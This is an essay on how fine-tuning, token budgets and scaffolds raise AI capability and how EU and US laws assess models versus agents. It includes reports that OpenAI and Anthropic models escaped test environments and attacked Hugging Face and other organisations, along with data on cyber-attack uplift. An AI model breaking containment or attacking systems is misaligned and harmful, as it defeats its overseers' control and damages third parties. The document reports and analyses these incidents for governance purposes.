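A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over later fine-tuning, but it can first test how capable fine-tuning could make the model. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with its open-weight model, gpt-oss. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. The fine-tuned model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its own "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. OpenAI cited these findings in deciding to release the weights.

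This is a much better test than scoring the model as shipped, because OpenAI's team had more skill and computing power than most people who would try this. But OpenAI chose the methods and wanted to release the model. The estimate also dates from one summer, and people can keep fine-tuning the published weights as training data and tools improve.

Davidson and colleagues had recommended a safety buffer for this situation. Testers would use the best enhancements they have, treat the score as a lower bound, and trigger protective measures before the model reaches a dangerous level. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which they cite, counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time.

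### What a larger budget buys

The most direct evidence on inference budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents far larger token budgets than testers usually allow. AISI's limit was 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

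The success rate is therefore roughly a + b·log₂(T), where T is the number of tokens and b is the gain per doubling. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 25 times the budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The next 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

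AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from later in 2026, covers more fields. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The effect on time horizons was larger. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, here 80%, measured by how long a skilled human would need. On short cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the measured trend in recent progress about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of a large budget.

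If the token limit is too low, agents fail long tasks first. Using its own tasks and software tasks from METR, a research organisation, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as the time a human would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

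It is debatable whether a bigger budget adds capability in these cases or only reveals what the agent could already do. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why inference costs may rise: agents may be doing bigger jobs, for which a human would also charge more, or they may be using more computing for a job of the same size. When the job is bigger, a test with a small budget interrupts the work, and many tests do something like this. The blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, notes that agents on one machine-learning benchmark spend a few dollars per attempt on tasks that would take hundreds of dollars of human labour. Ryan Greenblatt argued in February 2026 that METR's published cost curves probably also understate what a given sum can buy, because they show how an agent performs when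 it is cut off early, not what an agent set up for that budget could do.

### Where the curve flattens

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and do little when feedback is weak. But AISI acknowledges METR results suggesting that even some software tasks don't benefit from very high budgets. By contrast, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau on two simulated attacks. AISI tested such simulations with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and performance was probably still rising.

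*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tests four agents on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but their gains shrank at the largest budgets. The paper measures quality in Elo points, which are also used to rate chess players. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. If an agent makes ten times as many independent attempts and keeps the best, the odds are ten to one that the best result comes from the larger batch, so repetition alone should add 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget. At the largest budgets, all four agents gained less than that overall, so it would be better to start again several times than to continue one attempt, provided that someone can tell which result is best.

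If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5%, twenty attempts give a 64% chance, but this helps only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. A hacker sees immediately which attempt got in, while a factory comparing twenty purchasing plans may not know which is right. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, across ten leading models, longer runs reached a plateau and parallel attempts often contained a good answer that the agent failed to choose.

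Using more tokens also does not guarantee better results. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 successive releases of one scaffold, in which token use nearly doubled without a significant gain in score.

### A thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an example of what agents can do with a large inference budget. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under a researcher's direction, using about 6 billion output tokens and a platform built for such work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt by 1,000 agents, which had ordinary programming tools, a shared database and no steering from a researcher. The second attempt took 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens.

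That makes about 2 billion output tokens, which would cost an outside customer about $80,000 at the $40 per million listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), plus the cost of input tokens. Mathematicians had long wanted this proof in computer-checked form, and nobody had to retrain the model to get it.

But the experiment doesn't show how much of the result came from the budget. The second team had a newer model and 47 lemmas (intermediate results) that the first had already proved, and Martin reports no run in which a single agent tried the whole proof. The task also suits large groups of agents, because they could divide the proof into separate statements and a program could check each one. Work that is harder to divide may gain less. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat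 one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat one another as peers with their own goals.

### Ord's argument about training thresholds

Laws that count training compute use it as a rough sign of capability. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues that inference weakens the connection between the two. He suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might, with 10,000 times more inference, perform like one trained with 10^27. It would then match models far above the EU's threshold without crossing it. Ord expects the problem to appear first on a few important tasks, where someone might pay 100,000 times the usual cost.

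The main reply is *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. It estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 10^1.4, or 25, times more inference compute. A cut by a factor of 1,000 would then require about 10^4.2, or 16,000, times more, so MIRI and Ord nearly agree on how much inference can replace a given amount of training. They place different weight on the limits to this substitution. In MIRI's data, performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every period, and models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget. Larger models also gain more per token on hard, long tasks. Ord accepts that plateaus exist but thinks companies keep pushing them further out, and points to OpenAI's o3, which could use 10,000 times more compute than the smallest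 of the company's earlier reasoning models.

The reply is convincing for products in everyday use. AISI's average attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, so 25 times as much would be about $250. A factory won't pay that for every order of bolts when a larger model does the job for less. But someone who needs only one success, such as a criminal attacking a valuable network, might pay it. The only real obstacle is then the plateau, and AISI has found the least sign of one in cyberattacks.

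Ord would keep the training-compute thresholds. Heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute. Ord would have regulators assess models with the inference budgets that people could actually use, and considers a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, though this would make the rule more complicated. A training threshold can still identify models that deserve a close look, but on this evidence, falling below it is a poor reason to assume that a model is harmless.

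A developer can also use inference for training, by having a model work at great length on many problems and training a new model on the best results. The new model may give similar answers without working at such length. The computing used for this does count towards the EU's threshold, Ord notes, but the duties only begin when the developer puts the model on the market.

### Who can afford it

| Enhancement | Rough cost | Who can pay |
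|---|---|---|
| New prompt, tool or scaffold | Mostly labour | Any software firm |
| Narrow fine-tuning | Usually under 1% of the original training compute | Most firms, if they have access to the weights or a fine-tuning service |
| One long attempt at a hard task | About $10 on average, under $60 at most, in AISI's tests | Almost anyone |
| A team of 1,000 agents for a day | About $80,000 in output tokens | Companies, universities, governments |
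| Post-training as large as the first training run | About 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, by Ord's account | A few developers |

Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of about $50 million for the training compute of a model like GPT-4, so 1% of that cost is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. These sums leave out labour, which can cost more than the compute. For example, people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps to train one maths checker. Labelling them would take over a thousand hours at five seconds per step.

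Cost matters less for fine-tuning than for inference, because fine-tuning only has to be done once, while users pay for inference on every task. If someone trains an adapter for an open-weight model and posts it online, anyone with the model can use the adapter for free. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can also see unusually heavy use and cap it, but it can't do this when people run the model on their own machines.

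## What does the EU AI Act assess, the model or the system?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. The duties for a general-purpose AI model depend on what the model can do, with training compute used as a rough measure. The duties for an AI system, such as a finished agent, depend mainly on the use its provider intends.

The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* recounts that the Act's initial draft did not cover general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them as generative AI spread. This history helps explain why the Act has separate rules for models and systems, with only a few connections between them.

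### What counts as a model or a system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. The wording closely follows the OECD's revised definition. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many different systems.

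The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front that guide its interpretation, distinguish models from systems. Recital 97 states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is "based on a general-purpose AI model" and can serve a variety of purposes. A chatbot fits that description, but the purchasing agent from the earlier example probably doesn't, because it only buys things. The Act doesn't define "AI model" by itself, so it doesn't settle whether a trained filter or a retrieval tool is part of the main model.

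"Agent" isn't a legal category in the AI Act. In its official guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and will also be an AI system, because it usually has an interface. The rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems therefore both apply to it. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

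| | General-purpose AI model | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Capability, estimated from training compute | Intended purpose |
| Where the strictest duties begin | Above 10^25 FLOP, or on designation by the Commission | Use as a safety component of certain products, or for a purpose on the Act's list |
| Who has most of the duties | The model's provider | The system's provider |
| Who supervises | The Commission's AI Office | Usually national authorities |
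| When the strictest duties become enforceable | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### Counting training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower of the two compute thresholds, which does not appear in the Act itself. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act and are not binding. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. However, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count, and a model below the threshold does if it handles an unusually wide range of tasks. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training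 data.

Article 51(2) sets the higher threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Above it, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore treats it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks it poses to society at large, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A code of practice explains how to do the testing.

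For many language models, a developer can estimate total training compute as C ≈ 6·P·D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six counts about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to learn from it. For instance, the model behind the purchasing agent would reach its 5×10^25 FLOP with 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, so a developer that reports 9×10^24 may be slightly over the threshold.

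Which computing counts toward the training total matters more than the formula for calculating it. The Commission counts the first large training run, later fine-tuning, and the computing used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer has a model write 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the computing used to write all 100 counts. The Commission doesn't count evaluations, research that only teaches the staff something, or the training of a separate model that grades answers.

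When a developer distils a "parent" model, that is, trains a smaller model to imitate it, the compute used to train the parent doesn't count either. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a parent and 8×10^24 FLOP for a smaller model, including the compute used to generate the parent's answers for its training. Only the 8×10^24 FLOP is recorded for the smaller model, which puts it below the threshold, even though much of what it can do comes from a model far above the threshold.

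Neither of the Commission's lists mentions running a finished model for customers. Recital 111 refers to computing meant to enhance the model "prior to deployment", which on a natural reading leaves out ordinary use after release. Everything the Commission expressly includes also ends up shaping the model's parameters, which a customer's token budget doesn't do. An agent with a limit of 50 million tokens per task therefore has the same legal compute total as one with a limit of a million, even though AISI measured gains between such budgets. Someone could still argue that customer use counts, because the Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

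### Challenging the presumption

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notification can be due before training is finished. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

The developer behind the purchasing agent would most obviously argue that better models have overtaken its own. The European Commission has said that the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" will move as the most advanced models improve, so a model may qualify at first and later stop qualifying. The developer would have to support its case with benchmark results or forecasts, and the Commission strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on capability, including the model's expected tool use. The developer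 can't rely on safeguards such as filters, because the Commission treats them as ways to manage the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The stricter duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

### Designation, and the tools a model can use

The other route to systemic-risk status doesn't require any particular amount of compute. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, also advises the Commission on classifying models. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The provider of a designated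 model can ask for a reassessment after at least six months and must give new reasons.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation. Several describe the model or its training, such as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the amount of computation used for training. Two describe the model's reach. For example, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. Point (e) concerns benchmarks and evaluations, and includes the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to".

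A model can use tools only through a scaffold, so point (e) makes a product feature part of the test of the model. The European Commission confirms in its guidance on agents that autonomy and tool use can be decisive in whether a model is designated.

The Commission could designate the distilled model with a recorded total of 8×10^24 FLOP if its developer offered it with a web browser and a machine for running code, and it then performed as well as the leading models on cybersecurity tasks. The designation would apply to the model, not to that setup, so the developer would have the stricter duties even if most customers never turned the browser on.

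Point (e) is less clear when an outside firm connects the tools. On a narrow reading, it covers only tools the model's developer supplies, so the developer would not have to answer for products it has never seen. A broad reading would include any tools that people can realistically attach. The broad reading seems more sensible for a test of capability, because a model that does well in someone else's scaffold usually had the ability already. But the narrow reading is easier to apply, and neither the Annex nor the Commission's guidance on agents specifies which one applies.

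The Annex also does not specify a scaffold or inference budget for the evaluations, although either can change a model's score considerably. Procedural rules for the Commission's own evaluations have applied since 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission selects outside experts.

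### Judging a system by its purpose

A system can be "high-risk" in two ways. It can be a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to check that product. Or its intended purpose can be listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, although some listed systems that pose no significant risk are exempt. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make human oversight possible and show that it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. These requirements apply to the finished system, including its scaffold and tools.

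Capability plays no direct part in deciding which systems are high-risk. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while a highly capable agent that orders bolts is not. The classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, takes the same approach to safety components. A component counts only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so software that only makes a factory more efficient does not count.

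The test works less well for an agent with no particular purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argued that users of tools like ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot decide what to do with them, so the user rather than the provider defines the intended purpose. The user might then take on a provider's duties for a high-risk use.

In May 2026, the European Commission took a different approach in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under the draft, a provider that presents its system as broadly useful, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is also offering it for those uses. The system then counts as high-risk, particularly if those uses are feasible and foreseeable given what it can do. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

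The Commission's position is closer to the text, because Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by what the provider intends. DLA Piper's argument is more convincing where a provider has clearly excluded a use and a customer goes ahead anyway. That case falls under the Act's separate rules on later changes. The draft isn't binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected the final version by the end of the year (*Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, 2026).

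The draft would also make capability relevant again to the test for systems, because capability affects which high-risk uses are foreseeable. If an agent can only write emails, few are. With a better scaffold and access to personnel files, the same agent could rank employees for promotion. A provider that sells it as an assistant for any office task would then have to exclude that use clearly or accept the high-risk duties.

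### The purchasing agent on both tracks

The developer of the purchasing agent's model trained it with 5×10^25 FLOP and supplies it through an online interface. The developer is therefore the provider of a model with systemic risk, unless the Commission accepts an argument that the model poses no such risk. The software firm is the provider of an AI system that isn't high-risk, because buying factory supplies is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the agent has no safety function. The firm fine-tuned the model on past orders, but used far too little compute to become a provider of the model as well.

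The firm still must not build an agent that manipulates people in harmful ways, which Article 5 prohibits for any system. Since August 2026 it has also had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, for example when the agent negotiates with a supplier's sales staff.

The firm could raise the agent's spending limit from €5,000 to €500,000, give it a browser and let it use 20 times as many tokens. The agent would become more capable and could do more damage, but its legal category would stay the same on both tracks. If the firm instead added a simple feature that assigns shifts to warehouse workers based on their past performance, the agent would probably become high-risk, because Annex III covers the allocation of work based on individual behaviour. If the firm switched to a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, the systemic-risk duties would no longer apply to the model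 inside its product, even if a better scaffold kept the agent just as capable.

The Act therefore assesses both finished agents and models, selecting agents by their purpose and models by their capability. The main test of a model's capability does not account for most of what happens after training, and neither set of rules has a threshold for the capability of a particular configuration.

### What is in force in late 2026

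The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

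The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 as well, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Systems with a purpose listed in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027, and those that are part of regulated products have until 2 August 2028. For more than a year, the EU can therefore enforce its strictest rules for models but not those for the agents that companies build on them.

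The Omnibus also changed who supervises an agent. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, now has exclusive authority over a system if one company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions for which national authorities remain responsible, including regulated products, some of the high-risk uses in Annex III, law enforcement, border control, banks and courts.

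A single regulator can therefore examine both Claude and Claude Code, because Anthropic makes both. It can check how much the scaffold adds to the model's capability and ask Anthropic about it. For the purchasing agent, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the agent. If the agent does harm because of how the two work together, neither regulator is responsible for both.

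### Has a model in testing been "placed on the market"?

The first test of the new powers concerns what models did while they were not serving customers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

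Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission itself has said only that it is assessing the replies.

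The companies have a serious defence because the Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, and Article 2(8) excludes testing before release. Lawyers told reporters that the incidents therefore fall outside the Act.

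Some purely internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission includes use for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that runs its customer accounts with an unreleased model would be covered. Testing is harder to fit into either category. It is arguably essential for providing a product, but if that were enough, the exemption for research and testing would cover almost nothing.

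A break-in could affect people's rights if it exposed personal data, and the Commission has asked whether the attacks hit any organisations based in the EU. But the guidelines refer to processes for which a company uses the model, and neither company was deliberately using its model to attack anyone. Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an agent escaping from a laboratory fits that definition poorly.

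The Commission has a better argument if the tested models were developed from models already on the market. Its guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large training run as one model, with a lifecycle that begins at the start of that run. A new version that a company fine-tunes and tests in private would then count as already on the market, and the duty to assess its risks would apply throughout the testing. This argument fails if the model came from a new training run.

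If the company later releases a model, the Commission can still cite the notification duty, which may begin before training ends, and its own view that risk assessment should continue throughout a model's life. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But these duties apply to a "provider", which Article 3(3) defines as someone who places the model on the market. A company that never releases a model is therefore not its provider, however capable the model is, unless the company's internal use falls into one of the Commission's two categories. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, so if either company contests a fine, the Court of Justice of the EU will ultimately decide how far the exemption for testing extends.

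## What do laws in the United States and China assess?

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of advanced AI models, so the binding American rules come from the states, mainly California and New York. Like the EU, both states use training compute to decide which models to regulate, but their threshold is ten times as high. China's rules on generative AI apply to the service that a company offers to the public, whichever model it uses.

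The purchasing agent's model, trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, is subject to the EU's strictest model duties but falls outside both state laws. Those laws could apply only if its developer moved to a larger model, such as one trained with 2×10^26 FLOP.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The total number of operations includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

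If a developer trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and later uses another 1.5×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05×10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. During reinforcement learning the model attempts many problems and learns from the results, so the computing for those attempts presumably counts too. Computing used to run the finished model for customers doesn't count because it isn't training, so using more computing at inference can't turn a model into a frontier model.

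In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train such a model, even if it never releases it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore couldn't avoid the law by arguing that a model in testing isn't yet on the market, as they can argue in the EU. Large frontier developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers matters such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must also add summaries of their risk assessments to each report. They must separately publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test for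 dangerous capabilities and act on the results.

Assessments under SB 53 concern whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incidents listed in the statute include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A developer testing for such capabilities has to choose a scaffold, tools and an inference budget, but SB 53 doesn't prescribe any of them. Instead, it relies on public disclosure. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for making a materially false statement about its risks or for not following its own framework.

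The compute threshold may change. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a company can know before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, though outsiders often have to estimate it. An agent's capability score does badly on the first criterion, because nobody knows the score until someone has built and tested the agent.

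### Could a better scaffold trigger a new report?

The developer might leave the model's weights unchanged but release it in a much better scaffold, with a web browser and a machine for running code. Whether it must then produce a new report depends on the meaning of "substantially modified", which the California Legislature did not define.

Most of the text of SB 53 suggests that adding a scaffold to a model doesn't count as modifying it. The statute treats "other software" as separate from the model. For example, its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for "combination with other software", and a scaffold fits that description. The statute names two kinds of modification, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and both change the model's weights. It then adds "other material modifications". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only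 things similar to those listed, so this one may not cover a scaffold, which leaves the weights unchanged.

But the statute also defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is very close to the OECD's definition of an AI *system*. Under this definition, the whole agent could be the "model", and a new scaffold would modify it. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally in line with its purposes, which include alerting the public to serious risks from the most advanced AI. But this broad reading is hard to fit with the rest of the definition, because a foundation model has to be trained on a broad dataset and ordinary scaffold code isn't trained.

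In practice, the developer will probably decide which changes require a new report, because a large developer must explain in its framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to need one. If the framework lists new tools as a reason, the developer must follow it or risk a fine. If it lists only retraining, the developer could probably switch on something like GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 adapter without publishing a new report. Two companies could therefore make the same change under the same law, and only one would have to publish a report.

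An outside firm that builds the scaffold has no duties under SB 53 because it hasn't trained a frontier model.

### Could a small firm count as having trained a frontier model?

The firm behind the purchasing agent might fine-tune the 2×10^26 model on past orders, using 10^22 operations. The total for the resulting model is about 2.0001×10^26, because the original training run counts. The firm has made, and partly trained, a model that meets the definition of a frontier model. It would be odd if that put a small software firm in the same legal category as OpenAI.

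The definition of a frontier developer probably prevents this. It covers a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. The firm itself used one ten-thousandth of that amount.

The narrow reading is much better. A lawyer could still argue that the definition refers back to the rule for counting compute, and that this rule includes the original run no matter who paid for it, but then the words "the person has used" would mean very little. The legislature also said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it left smaller companies' models to possible later legislation.

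The broad reading would place little burden on a small firm. The firm would have to publish a basic report, but the statute's fines for missing reports apply only to large frontier developers. Under the broad reading, a supermarket chain with $10 billion in revenue that did the same fine-tuning would be a large frontier developer. It would have to write a framework and could be fined for not following it.

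The narrow reading also has a drawback, because it can leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. If one company publishes a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2×10^25 more, the total is 1.1×10^26, which makes the result a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so nobody has to report on the model.

### New York's RAISE Act

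New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same unit for models as California's law. It has the same definitions of foundation model, frontier model and frontier developer, and it also leaves "substantially modified" undefined, so it raises the same doubts about scaffolds and small firms. The law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

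The main difference is that New York bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement about the company. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but not what any model can do. The developer must renew it every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially. Connecting a model to a browser would therefore not require early renewal, although selling its weights would.

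The office that administers New York's law can consider further reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency, and it could conceivably use this power to ask about scaffolds or tools. California's statute gives its agencies no comparable general power over what developers report.

The version of New York's RAISE Act signed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for them cost more than $5 million, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. The amended text dropped this clause, so a distilled model now counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. The amendment also identifies large developers by their revenue instead of their computing costs, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

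Illinois lawmakers have passed a bill, SB 315, that follows the same framework as the two state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The bill that covered scaffolds

California had nearly adopted a much broader unit of assessment. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with their "derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies modified without fine-tuning, some fine-tuned copies, and copies "combined with other software".

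The bill also defined a "post-training modification" as any change to a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and integration into other software. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol that explained how its tests would assess the risks of such modifications. The developer also had to take reasonable care that derivatives of the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

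A product built on a covered model could therefore be a derivative, and the model's developer would have had to consider it in advance. This fits the evidence that a scaffold or a little fine-tuning can add a great deal of capability, but it would have required the developer to foresee products that other people hadn't designed yet. The bill eased this burden by excluding harm from a combination with other software if the model hadn't materially contributed to that software's ability to cause the harm. For example, a developer wouldn't have been responsible if its model had only written routine emails for a dangerous program.

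SB 1047 also moved responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, by treating them as the developer of a new covered model. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, this threshold is 30% of the original compute, close to the one-third in the EU's guidance. But because the bill's compute threshold was a fixed number, it would have been only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

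Read literally, the bill's clause on fine-tuning counted a copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so it didn't cover a copy that someone had stripped of its safeguards for $5,000. The clause on other software would usually have covered that copy, since nobody can use weights without software to run them.

In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's choice of unit. He criticised it for focusing on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and for ignoring whether a system is used in a high-risk setting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold but stopped covering derivatives of the models. The legislature thus responded to the veto with a law that covers less of the finished product and imposes much lighter duties.

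### Federal proposals

The main AI bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would replace much of the state law. The sponsors' summary, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, lists SB 53 and RAISE among the statutes the bill's preemption clause targets.

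The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model. Unlike the state laws, it defines a substantial modification, as a significant change in how the model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing a model's weights and adding a new feature.

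Under that definition, a scaffold could clearly trigger a report. Giving a model a browser would add a new feature, and the only question left would be whether it was significant enough. The definition is somewhat circular, because a change counts only if it requires a risk assessment, and developers need to know which changes require one. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue criteria.

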